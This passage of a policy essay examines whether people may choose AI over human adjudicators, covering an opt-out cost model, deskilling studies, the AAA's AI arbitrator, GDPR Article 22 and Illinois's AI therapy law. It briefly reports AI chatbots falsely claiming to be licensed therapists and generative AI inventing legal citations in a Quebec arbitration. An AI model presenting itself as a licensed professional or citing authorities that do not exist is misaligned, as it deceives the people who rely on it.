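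The solution at 80 per cent is a tipping point. If 82 per cent of residents had left, the extra cost would be about $1,311, and 87 per cent would prefer the AI. After they left, the extra cost would exceed $1,500, more than anyone would pay, and the tribunal would have no cases.

The outcome depends heavily on how much residents value human hearings:

| Highest value, *V* | Opt-outs settle at | Tipping point | Human hearings left |
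|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | 33% | 80% | 6,667 |
| $1,200 | 50% | 67% | 5,000 |
| $1,170 | 56% | 62% | 4,444 |
| $1,160 | no stable point | none | 0 |

As *V* falls from $1,500 to $1,170, the tribunal loses cases gradually. If *V* falls by another $10, passing the limit of about $1,166, the tribunal loses the rest. A council that watched only the number of opt-outs might not realise that a tribunal with thousands of hearings a year was close to having none.

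In the model, as in Mill's factory, sensible individual choices can add up to a bad result. If the tenant is the first to leave, she adds two cents to the price of each of the other 9,999 hearings, which nobody would notice. But the increases total $200, her full share of the fixed costs.

When a third of the others have already left, a resident who values a human hearing at $450 gains $50 by opting out, because the hearing would cost him $500 extra. His departure saves the city $200, which is $300 of an adjudicator's time less $100 for an AI ruling. But the remaining users have to cover about $300 more of the fixed costs between them, so the residents as a group are $250 worse off. A fifth of all residents are in his position, valuing a human hearing at more than the $200 that their leaving saves but less than the $500 they would have to pay.

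In this example, residents would together be about $167,000 a year better off under a ban on opting out than with unrestricted opt-outs. They would do better still if the only people who opted out were the 13 per cent who value a human hearing at less than $200, as would happen if taxes covered the fixed costs. Defenders of a binding right can therefore use the model against unrestricted opt-outs, and defenders of exemptions can use it against a ban.

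To include the need for practice, suppose that the city must keep at least 20 adjudicators and that each needs 120 cases a year. The tribunal then needs 2,400 cases, so at most 76 per cent of residents can opt out. The highest possible stable point is about 59 per cent, well below this limit. In this model, rising costs would therefore empty the tribunal before a gradual loss of practice did. The practice limit would matter after a shock, such as a strike that closed the hearing rooms and sent 78 per cent of residents to the AI. Prices would slowly bring people back, because 78 per cent is below the tipping point, but by then the adjudicators would be out of practice.

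The model leaves out a good deal:

- Courts seldom charge the full cost. Where taxes pay for most of it, users barely notice a rise in cost per hearing, and the pressure to close the tribunal comes from the council's budget instead.
- Willingness to pay depends on wealth. A poor tenant might care about a human hearing as much as a rich landlord and still be unable to afford it.
- Values may be bunched together. If most residents valued a human hearing at about $600, a small rise in price could drive them all away at once.
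- Hearings can change. People would pay less for an adjudicator who had lost her skills, and more for one who could see them next week.
- A dispute has two sides, and the landlord might refuse the AI.
- Residents with AI rulings also benefit from having people who can check the machine, and the model counts this benefit as zero.

### What happens to people's skills

No study seems to have followed judges who heard fewer cases because litigants preferred AI. *Man and machine* organises the research on AI and judging around how well the tools predict, how they compare with people, and how their advice changes judges' decisions. Whether judges become worse at judging is a separate question. Researchers have studied loss of skill much more in medicine, where they can count what a doctor finds.

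The best-known study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The system marked possible growths on the doctor's screen, and the centres switched it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

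Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients (226 of 795). After it was introduced, they found one in 22.4 per cent of patients (145 of 648) when working without it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower.

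This is a large drop in three months for such experienced people, but AI may not have caused it. The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres had room for more people from their waiting lists, and their diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists further objections: the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel, and neither the number of adenomas per patient nor the detection of advanced adenomas fell significantly. But the average number of adenomas per patient did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43, and a larger study might have found the difference significant. The average number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

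On days with AI, the doctors in the study found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. The doctors may have lost more skill than the AI could make up for, but it is also possible that the later patients had fewer adenomas.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal, published under the same title as the study, suggest that doctors who can rely on a machine for one task may shift their attention to others. They think this becomes dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the machine is unavailable or wrong. Three of the study's researchers replied that they had designed it to generate hypotheses, and that trials are now needed to test whether the effect is real. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

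A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
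|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. Of the six experienced doctors, three did worse at the end than at the beginning and three did better. The trial provides weaker evidence about the inexperienced doctors because some of them performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase, and they had many months to improve.

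Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. The loss may therefore be real but temporary. Yuichi Mori co-authored both studies, so he is well placed to compare them.

Neither study shows what happens when professionals have fewer cases. The Polish doctors performed only about 18 per cent fewer colonoscopies without AI than before, which hardly seems enough to explain the drop. If AI was responsible, the more likely reason is that they had got used to waiting for its markers. But adjudicators whose litigants opt out would simply have fewer hearings, and would still conduct them without AI. The colonoscopy evidence is more worrying for a hybrid procedure, because adjudicators would then be using AI all day. If a city refused the tenant's request in order to protect its adjudicators' skills, and then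 gave them AI drafts to save time, it might damage those skills more than her opt-out would.

Accountants provide a closer comparison, because software took over their tasks entirely. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) studied a group who lost an automated system, which did not use AI. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), the accountants had used it for more than a decade and had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. A later case study by the same researchers, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), found that reliance on automation made both workers and their organisation complacent, and that workers and managers might both fail to notice the loss of skill. If adjudicators are similar, the city would have to test them, because they might not know whether they are still competent.

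New adjudicators may be at greater risk than experienced ones because they have yet to acquire the skill. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems in a session of about 15 minutes. They let a randomly chosen group use an AI assistant, then removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used the assistant solved 57 per cent of those last problems, and the others solved 74 per cent. That gap probably overstates the effect, because the researchers had excluded people who solved too few problems earlier, and weak participants in the AI group could avoid exclusion by copying the assistant's answers. In a second experiment that avoided this problem, the figures were 71 and 77 per cent.

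People's results seemed to depend on how they used the assistant. Those who said they had mostly asked it for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, compared with 76 per cent for those who had asked for hints or clarifications. Participants chose how to use it, so the difference may partly reflect existing differences between them. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles, where later performance was more closely associated with how much people kept reasoning independently than with how often they asked for help. Scientific American also describes an Anthropic trial in which 52 software engineers completed a coding task and then took a quiz about it. Those prompted to use AI scored 50 per cent, and the others scored 67 per cent.

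These experiments isolate the effect of AI better than the Polish study does, but they concern brief exercises, and failing to learn something is different from forgetting it. Some evidence also suggests that training with AI can improve later performance. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six endoscopists and found that those trained with AI later did better on quality measures when working independently.

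For the city, the evidence supports keeping some fully human cases for trainees, but it doesn't establish how many. In medicine, Pedersen and colleagues cite research suggesting that trainees need about 325 colonoscopies on men and 539 on women to reach an adequate detection rate. If an adjudicator needed 500 disputes to become competent, she would take more than four years at 120 a year. Nobody seems to have calculated how many disputes an adjudicator actually needs, so the model's 76 per cent limit could be far too high or far too low.

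### Precedents and vanishing trials

Economists' concern about the supply of precedents predates AI judges. In *Adjudication as a Private Good* (1979), William Landes and Richard Posner considered what would happen if private judges competed for business. According to a summary on FindLaw, they expected such a market to produce competent and impartial judges, because both parties have to agree on the judge, but they also expected it to produce too few rules. A judge who announces a clear rule helps many people who will never pay him, so he has too little reason to announce one. Landes and Posner thought he might even avoid explaining his decisions, since clear rules prevent disputes and would leave him with fewer customers.

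If the tenant and her landlord hire a private AI arbitrator, this argument applies to the company that runs it. It applies less to an AI run by the city, which has no customers to lose and could publish every ruling. But a published ruling becomes a precedent only if later deciders have to follow it. If the AI learned from past human rulings, it would have little to go on in the first dispute over an electric bicycle fire, and someone would still have to decide whether its answer should become the rule for everybody.

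The number of precedents the city loses depends on which disputes leave the tribunal. Suppose one dispute in 50 raises a new question, so the tribunal could settle 200 such questions a year. If a third of disputes left at random, about 133 of those questions would remain, and most new questions would probably still reach an adjudicator before long. If only routine disputes left, all 200 would remain.

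In the worst case, the important disputes would be the first to leave the courts. The legal scholar Marc Galanter pointed out in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) that parties who go to court often can settle the cases likely to produce a rule they don't want. Similarly, a landlord company that expected to lose a dispute over a clause in all its leases might offer the tenant a little money to agree to an AI ruling that bound nobody else. A few hundred opt-outs of this kind could do more harm to the law than thousands in ordinary deposit disputes.

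*The Vanishing Trial* (Galanter, 2004) later documented a large real withdrawal of cases from human judgment. The share of American federal civil cases resolved by trial fell from 11.5 per cent in 1962 to 1.8 per cent in 2002, and the number of trials had fallen by 60 per cent since the mid-1980s. Trials before a judge alone, which most resemble the tribunal's hearings, declined fastest. Galanter and Frozena counted 1,026 of them in 2009, 15 per cent of the 1984 total, while jury trials had fallen to 41 per cent of their 1984 total.

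Few American cases reach trial, yet Galanter's 2005 testimony to the US Senate describes a legal world that had been growing vigorously, with more lawyers, spending and authoritative legal material. *The Visible Trial* offers one explanation of how judges may stay competent without many trials. It describes judging as a continuous process "guided by but not destined for trial", in which judges assess a case and tell the parties what they think along the way, so a judge may have plenty to decide even in a case that never reaches trial.

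This is mildly encouraging for the tenant's side, since the public courts survived a very large fall in trials, their most important procedure. But most of those cases stayed in the courts until they ended, while the tenant's dispute might never reach an adjudicator. Parties who settle also usually try to predict what a court would do, which is possible only while courts keep deciding some cases. Galanter's figures measure the number of trials, not how well judges conduct them, so a loss of trial skills could have gone unrecorded.

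### A threshold that can be measured

School vaccination shows how exemptions can threaten a shared good that needs enough people to take part. Epidemiologists can estimate roughly how many exemptions are safe. If one infected person would infect *R* others in a population with no immunity, an outbreak will tend to die out once the immune share of the population is above:

1 − 1/*R*

Epidemiologists usually put *R* at 12 to 18 for measles, which gives a threshold of about 92 to 94 per cent. The vaccine fails in a few people, so health authorities aim to vaccinate about 95 per cent. They can therefore excuse roughly one child in 20, including those who can't have the vaccine for medical reasons.

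*Nonmedical Exemptions to School Immunization Requirements* (Omer, Pan and colleagues, 2006) compared American states and found that whooping cough was about 50 per cent more common where exemptions were easy to get. The states may have differed in other ways, but the result is what one would expect if more exemptions let the disease spread.

Averages can also be misleading. A state might vaccinate 95 per cent of its children and still have a school where a third are unvaccinated, and measles could spread quickly there. Similarly, if nearly everyone with a rent arrears dispute opted out of the tribunal and chose the AI, adjudicators might forget how to handle arrears even though they still heard thousands of other disputes. The city should therefore count opt-outs by type of dispute.

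The comparison fails in other respects, mostly in the tenant's favour. Measles vaccination can tolerate only about 5 per cent of children opting out, while the hypothetical tribunal could survive losing a third or even half of its cases. An unvaccinated child can also infect a baby directly, whereas the tenant only withholds practice from an adjudicator. Adjudicators can partly replace that practice by working on old disputes, but there is no similar substitute for the protection a baby loses when other children go unvaccinated.

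Other differences count against her. Epidemiologists have a formula, based on biology, for their threshold, but the city has no equivalent. Adjudicators' skills may decline steadily rather than collapse at a particular point, which would make any limit on opt-outs somewhat arbitrary. Recovery would also be slower, because a city that had lost its adjudicators might need years to train replacements, while a health service that noticed an outbreak could vaccinate a school in days.

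### Why departures might help the tribunal

If the tribunal is overloaded, however, opting out benefits the people who stay, at least until the queue is gone. Suppose residents wait a year for a human hearing. When the tenant chooses the AI, everyone behind her in the queue moves up a place.

Ware (2013), in *Is Adjudication a Public Good?*, makes a similar argument for arbitration. He would like governments to spend much more on courts but doubts that they will. He notes that taxes heavily subsidise litigants' use of the courts and presents private arbitration as an alternative to crowded courts. If the tenant pays for her own AI ruling, the city saves the subsidy as well as the adjudicator's time.

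*AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (2025) cites a 2021 prediction by Winter that AI judges could reduce caseloads and let people in the legal system concentrate on designing better laws instead of managing minor disputes. Whether this happens depends on what governments do with the savings.

Suppose the tribunal has 50 adjudicators who hear 200 disputes each. If a third of the disputes leave the tribunal and the city keeps all the adjudicators, each hears about 133 and can spend 50% more time on each one. Someone with a difficult case about a disabled tenant's adaptations might get a whole day instead of an hour. But if the city dismisses 17 adjudicators to save money, the others still hear about 200 disputes each. They stay in practice, but nobody gets a longer hearing. The city can use each hour freed by the departures to improve hearings or to cut spending, but not both.

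Longer hearings also cost more. In the model, making each hearing 50 per cent longer would raise its direct cost from $300 to $450. With *V* still at $1,500, opt-outs would settle at 50 per cent instead of one third, and the tipping point would fall from 80 to about 73 per cent. To keep opt-outs at one third, the longer hearings would have to raise the highest value residents place on a human hearing to $1,950. That could happen, since many people might gladly pay for an adjudicator who had time to read their papers, but the city couldn't assume it.

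In an overloaded tribunal, departures could shorten the queue and make other people less likely to leave, whereas in the model each departure encourages more. If a few thousand other people leave first, the tenant may be able to see an adjudicator next week and might not bother to leave. Which effect is stronger depends mainly on whether the tribunal starts with a long queue or with empty hearing rooms.

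Leaving only the hard cases to human judges could also make it harder to train new ones, because people usually learn on easy cases. A new adjudicator might spend her first year on missed rent and dirty ovens before anyone trusts her with a disputed eviction. In Scientific American, Rinta-Kahila expects AI to take over basic tasks that early-career workers once did, and he lists law among the professions at risk. If all the simple disputes go to the AI, experienced adjudicators may do better work for a decade while nobody learns to replace them.

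The first departures from an overloaded tribunal therefore probably help the people who stay, but later ones may hurt them. If the city keeps all 50 adjudicators and each needs 120 disputes a year to stay in practice, the tribunal needs 6,000 disputes a year, and it falls below that number once more than 40 per cent have left. The city could raise that threshold to 76 per cent by cutting the number of adjudicators to 20, but it would lose the extra time for hard cases.

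## How the law treats people who want a machine to decide

No legislature seems to have passed a law that allows AI decisions only until a certain number of people have chosen them. Under existing law, the tenant's chances of getting an AI decision depend on what kind of decision she wants, who else has to agree and which protections she can give up. Her chances are best in arbitration, where the parties have the most freedom to choose who judges them.

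### An AI arbitrator with a human signature

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to have a private arbitrator decide it. Courts usually enforce the arbitrator's decision, called an award, without asking whether it was right. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit organisation that administers such cases, launched an AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025. Its announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), limited the service to two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide from documents alone. According to The National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026), the AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards.

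Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), a case goes through these steps:

1. The claimant files a claim online and pays $2,500.
2. The respondent has 10 business days to accept the AI procedure. If the respondent refuses, the AAA refunds the fee, and a case that the parties had already agreed to arbitrate with the AAA goes to an ordinary arbitration.
3. The two sides take turns to send written arguments and evidence, with 10 business days for each turn.
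4. The AI summarises what each side has sent, and both sides can comment on the summaries.
5. The AI picks a human arbitrator from the AAA's roster. Either side can object, for example because of bias.
6. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons. The human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it, and then signs it.

The parties never see the draft, according to the American Arbitration Association (AAA) web page *AI Arbitrator*, so they can't tell how much the human changed. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* criticises the AAA for not having published firm guidance on how deeply the human must review the AI's work. The consent clause in the AAA's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) mentioned only reviewing, validating and finalising as the human's duties, and the AAA added "revising as needed" in February 2026. An arbitrator who sees no need for revision can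 presumably still sign after a quick look.

The AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (October 2025) said that early testing showed cases ending 20 to 25 per cent faster and costing at least 35 per cent less. Those figures can't have come from real awards, because they were published before the system launched. The AAA has since advertised cost savings of 35 to 45 per cent. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the system had not issued an award by March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it.

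The AAA's time estimate also doesn't fit the rules very well. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* quotes it as saying that a case could take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a saving of 40 to 50 per cent. The parties would have to file early to finish that quickly, because the rules allow them 40 business days, or eight weeks, to exchange documents before the AI drafts anything. Even the faster process would be too slow for the tenant, who wants her deposit this week, and the filing fee might exceed the deposit.

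She couldn't use the service yet anyway. In March 2026 the AAA expected to extend it to other kinds of dispute later that year, but Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026), a September survey, still describes it as a service for construction disputes. The AAA has moved faster with its Resolution Simulator, a nonbinding companion product announced in March that lets one side in a commercial or construction dispute see how an arbitrator might rule (American Arbitration Association, 2026). According to Bloomberg Government, the AAA eventually expects the AI arbitrator to handle consumer and employment cases. Those would be much more like the tenant's case, and consent would be a harder question because companies often put arbitration clauses in contracts that their customers and employees hardly read.

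Both parties must therefore choose the AI, and even together they can't remove the human from the procedure. That limit comes from the AAA's own rules. It protects both the parties, who might otherwise receive a badly mistaken draft as their award, and the AAA, which needs customers to trust its awards and courts to enforce them. It does less to preserve the shared capacity to judge, because an arbitrator who mostly reviews drafts may lose the habit of working without them. The AAA also keeps its awards confidential, so they add nothing to public precedent.

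A tenant who fears prejudice might still like the procedure, because the human who signs the award reads her documents and never meets her. But that advantage comes from not having a hearing, and a city could offer it without AI by letting adjudicators decide simple disputes on paper. The adjudicator might still learn something about her from her name or the photographs of her flat.

### Whether an award needs a human arbitrator

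Suppose the tenant and her landlord want an award that no human reviews. Some countries' laws don't allow this, even if both parties agree to it. The French Code of Civil Procedure allows only a natural person (a human being, not a company) to act as an arbitrator in a domestic case. Dutch law also refers to natural persons. Scotland's 2010 arbitration statute requires the arbitrator to be an individual, and the parties can't contract out of that rule.

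Legislators were not thinking of AI when they wrote these rules. The French rule adds that a company or other organisation named as arbitrator may only organise the arbitration. Its purpose seems to be to ensure that an identifiable person takes responsibility for the award, which applies to AI at least as well as to companies. This mainly serves the parties, who know whom to challenge for bias, but it also helps the courts that enforce awards. The French code does not include the rule among the domestic rules that carry over to international arbitration.

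Many other arbitration laws, including the American federal statute and the English Act of 1996, do not expressly require a human arbitrator. Neither does the Model Law, a template that the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law drew up for national legislatures. Supporters of AI awards can argue that arbitration rests on the parties' agreement, so a court should respect their choice unless a statute forbids it. Opponents can answer that the drafters assumed an arbitrator would be human. For example, the English Act ends an arbitrator's authority on his death, and the Model Law requires a "person" approached about an appointment to disclose anything that might cast doubt on his impartiality.

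Those provisions show what the drafters had in mind, but not that they would have objected to a machine. A legislature that wrote its traffic laws for horses before cars existed didn't necessarily mean to ban cars. Still, courts use the state's power to enforce awards, so the state can set conditions. Under the New York Convention, the treaty by which most countries enforce one another's arbitral awards, a court may refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with its own country's public policy. The parties can't waive this ground, because it protects the state's interests rather than theirs. A court in the country where the loser keeps his money might therefore refuse to enforce an AI award, even if the award is valid in the country where the parties obtained it.

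The court case closest to this dispute, *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec* (2026 QCCS 1360), does not settle it. A provider of accommodation for adults claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars in retroactive payments from a public health authority in Quebec. The arbitrator dismissed the claim because it missed a 90-day deadline in the contract. The provider and the association representing it asked the Superior Court to annul the arbitrator's decision.

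Arbitration Matters' *Québec* explains that an arbitrator cited legal writings and court decisions that either did not exist or were irrelevant, apparently because generative AI had produced them. They were the only authorities he offered for his own legal analysis, and his other citations repeated what the parties had sent him. The court concluded that he had probably abdicated part of his job. It annulled the award and told the parties to appoint someone else. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes this as apparently the first time a state court had set aside an AI-drafted award.

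The court annulled the award because the parties had chosen the arbitrator to decide, and he had let a machine do part of the work without checking it. The court rejected a separate argument that the 90-day deadline was unlawful, since a court hearing an application to annul an award may not correct an arbitrator's legal mistakes. If he had made the same decision badly but by himself, it would probably have stood.

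Neither party had agreed to that. If the tenant and her landlord both asked for an AI arbitrator, they could rely on the freedom to choose a decider, which the court was protecting in ARIHQ. But the court also listed dangers that consent would not remove, such as hidden bias and a loss of public confidence in justice. A loss of public confidence would affect people outside the dispute, so the parties might not be able to accept that risk on everyone's behalf.

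Commentators on the case disagree about how much of a decision parties could agree to give an AI. Arbitration Matters argues that they may entrust it with part or all of the decision, and that they would then have very little room to challenge the award. It adds that England's Master of the Rolls, one of the country's most senior judges, has questioned whether an AI arbitrator could be impartial and independent, while accepting that the parties' freedom remains the guiding principle. Wolters Kluwer concludes that AI can assist arbitrators but not replace them, because it is inherently incapable of genuine discretion.

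Arbitration Matters has the better reading of this judgment, which depended on what the parties had agreed. Its conclusion can't simply be applied in France or Scotland, where a statute stands in the way. Wolters Kluwer's claim about discretion may be right, but the invented citations that doomed this award don't prove it. Even if a system cited only real cases, whether it could exercise discretion would still be an open question. In the United States, *LaPaglia v. Valve* raised a similar complaint, that an arbitrator had outsourced his role by drafting with AI. That complaint also concerned the conduct of an appointed human, so it would tell us little about parties who appoint a machine.

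Even if no court would recognise the machine's decision as an award, the tenant and her landlord might treat it as a term of a contract. People already agree to be bound by a surveyor's valuation, and they could similarly agree to pay whatever an AI system decided. If the landlord then refused to pay, the tenant would have to sue him for breach of contract before a human judge, who could ask whether the agreement was fair and whether the AI had done what the parties expected. Consent can therefore probably keep humans out of a private settlement while both sides cooperate, but it is much less certain to do so once one side wants the state's help.

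### Consent under European data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR generally bars solely automated decisions that have legal effects or affect someone in a similarly significant way, and an order about a deposit would qualify. If the tenant lived in the EU, her explicit consent could permit such a decision, but whoever relied on her consent would still have to let her obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision.

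The article provides no way to waive these safeguards in advance, but nobody has to use them. If the AI rules in the tenant's favour, she can take her money and never speak to a human. If she loses, she can still ask for a human to review the decision. The safeguard serves her interests and she is free to ignore it, so it is far less intrusive than a compulsory hearing. Huq questions whether human reviewers reduce errors, which affects how useful the safeguard is but not whether it restricts her.

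The difficulty for the tenant is that a landlord who is a private individual has the same rights, since the ruling is about him as well. He must give explicit consent before the AI decides, and if he loses, he can ask for a human. The tenant might win and then spend months waiting for the human adjudicator she had hoped to avoid. A company landlord has no such rights, because the GDPR protects only natural persons. Only the tenant could then have the AI's decision reviewed under Article 22, although the tribunal's own rules might let the company appeal.

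Her consent also has to be free. According to the preamble to the GDPR, consent is unlikely to be free where there is a clear imbalance between the parties, particularly where one is a public authority. The city is a public authority, so a tick-box on its claim form isn't enough. It would have a better argument if it kept human hearings open on reasonable terms, so that nobody had to accept the AI to be heard. But if the AI takes a day and a hearing takes a year, a tenant who needs her deposit may feel she has no choice. The city's right to offer her the AI could therefore depend on how well it runs the human tribunal, which defenders of the collective right should welcome.

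A national legislature could avoid the problem by authorising AI rulings by statute, another exception to the rule in Article 22. The city would then not need anyone's consent. The statute would have to protect the people it affected, but Article 22 expressly guarantees human intervention only for decisions based on consent or a contract. The preamble recommends human intervention more generally. An elected legislature therefore has more freedom to impose machine decisions on people than the city has to offer them to volunteers. That is defensible if communities should make such decisions through legislation, but it shows that Article 22 was not designed around people who want a machine to decide.

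The preamble to the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, comes close to a collective right to human judgment. It states that AI may support judges but that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity", and it makes no exception for litigants who want a machine to decide. However, a preamble guides the interpretation of an EU law and does not create duties by itself. The Act's binding rules classify AI that helps courts apply the law as high-risk rather than prohibited, so its providers and users must meet conditions that include human oversight.

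#### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. Companies can already make a solely automated decision when it is necessary for a contract, but it is disputed whether a decision is "necessary" if a human could have made it instead. The Commission's main change would settle this dispute in companies' favour. The proposal would also reword the article as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed.

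EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, likewise described the proposal as a retreat from a general ban, and one that would make automated decisions easier.

The member states have been more cautious. In April 2026 the presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, circulated a compromise. According to its explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the compromise kept the prohibition with limited exemptions and moved into the preamble the Commission's point that a decision could be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The Council agreed its position on the whole package on 21 October 2026, according to its press release *Digital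 rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin once Parliament has agreed its own position, so Article 22 could still change.

This argument matters little to the tenant, because the Commission's proposal keeps the existing exception for explicit consent. The change would mostly help companies that want to automate decisions about people who have not asked for it. A bank could refuse a loan by algorithm without showing that a human couldn't have handled the application. Some customers might prefer that bank because it answers in seconds, but the contract exception would also apply to customers who would rather meet the manager.

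Britain has already gone further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the general restriction with one that applies mainly to decisions based on sensitive data, such as information about health. Although legislators wanted more automation, they kept the right to human intervention for other significant automated decisions.

### Illinois and the client who wants an AI therapist

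Consent has less effect under Illinois's law on AI therapy, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in August 2025. The act bars any person or company from offering therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

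Therapists can still use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and billing, and for supplementary work such as preparing notes. They need the client's written consent if they record or transcribe a session for supplementary work. The Act also exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy.

All these duties fall on providers. A man in Chicago who tells a chatbot about his depression every night breaks no law. But a company that obeys the Act can't sell him AI therapy, even if he understands the risks and signs a form accepting them. Illinois therefore goes further than a city that declines to run an AI tribunal, because it also bars private companies from offering the service.

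The Act's stated purpose is to protect people seeking therapy from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI systems, by ensuring that qualified professionals deliver it. It also affirms individual choice and access to community and faith-based support. It does not mention keeping therapists in practice or preserving a shared way of caring for one another. The limit is therefore meant to serve the clients themselves, which makes it more paternalistic than a collective right to human judgment would need to be. It resembles ordinary professional licensing, under which a patient can't consent to surgery by an unlicensed surgeon.

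Supporters have a good reply to the charge of paternalism, at least for some clients. A person in a crisis may struggle to compare therapists, and may believe a chatbot is qualified because it talks as though it were. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, which backed the law, cited cases in which AI had falsely identified itself as a licensed therapist. But protecting people from deception is at most soft paternalism, which doesn't justify stopping a well-informed adult from buying an honestly described product.

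Some critics think the law also restricts the wrong products. The makers of Ash, an app designed for emotional support, told users in Illinois that legislators had banned apps like theirs while leaving general chatbots free to cause harm. The company has an interest in saying so, but the complaint is plausible. The Act is harder to apply to a general chatbot that never claims to offer therapy, even if people use it for that purpose. Banning specialised apps could push some users towards systems whose designers gave less thought to suicide or psychosis.

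Other critics worry about people who can't get a human therapist at all. In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth College, Heinz and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to use an AI therapy chatbot called Therabot or to join a waiting list. Symptoms improved more among those who used the chatbot. Because the trial had no human-therapist group and the researchers monitored the conversations so that they could step in, it doesn't show that AI therapy is as good as human therapy or safe without supervision. But for someone who faces months on a waiting list, the comparison between AI therapy and waiting is the relevant one.

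Nevada restricted AI in mental health care shortly before Illinois did. Utah, also in 2025, let companies offer mental health chatbots but required them to tell users they are talking to an AI, and restricted what companies may do with users' data. A well-informed client who wants an AI therapist can have one in Utah. If the main danger is deception, Utah's approach addresses it while restricting him less, although disclosure won't help much if the chatbot gives dangerous advice.

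The Illinois law may also face federal pressure. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order did not invalidate any of them, since that takes a court or Congress. A month earlier, advisers to the Food and Drug Administration had met to discuss how it should regulate mental health devices that use generative AI. If the agency authorised one, Illinois could hardly call it unregulated. The state would then need another reason to require a licensed human, and might have to decide whether it was protecting clients or preserving human therapy for its own sake.

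### Defendants who would rather not have a jury

American criminal law has a much longer history of people asking for less human judgment than they are entitled to. The Constitution guarantees a jury in serious criminal cases, but some defendants would rather be tried by a judge alone. These cases show whether a right to one kind of decider includes a right to refuse it, though not whether a machine would be an acceptable alternative, since judges and juries are both human.

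In *Patton v. United States* (1930), a juror fell ill and both sides agreed to continue with the remaining eleven. The Supreme Court held that a defendant could waive a full jury, because the jury was mainly a protection for the accused. It rejected the view that the jury was part of the structure of government and so could not be waived. But it thought the jury so important that a waiver required the consent of the prosecution and the approval of the court.

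Mortimer Singer challenged that condition 35 years later. The government accused him of using the mail to cheat amateur songwriters, who sent him money to market their songs. He asked to be tried by a judge alone to save time. The judge was willing, but the prosecution refused, and a jury convicted him on 29 of 30 counts.

In *Singer v. United States* (1965), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the conviction. It held that being able to waive a right does not ordinarily entitle a defendant to its opposite. For example, a defendant may waive a public trial but can't insist on a secret one. The Constitution guaranteed Singer an impartial trial by jury, and he had received one. The Court added that the government, as a party, had a legitimate interest in having the case tried before the tribunal that the Constitution treats as most likely to produce a fair result.

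The tenant would face the same reply. Even if she can waive a human hearing, it doesn't follow that the city must give her an AI ruling. Her position is weaker than Singer's in one way, because a judge was already in the courtroom and ready to try him, whereas the city would have to build or buy an AI system for her. It is stronger in another, because her landlord agrees and Singer's opponent did not.

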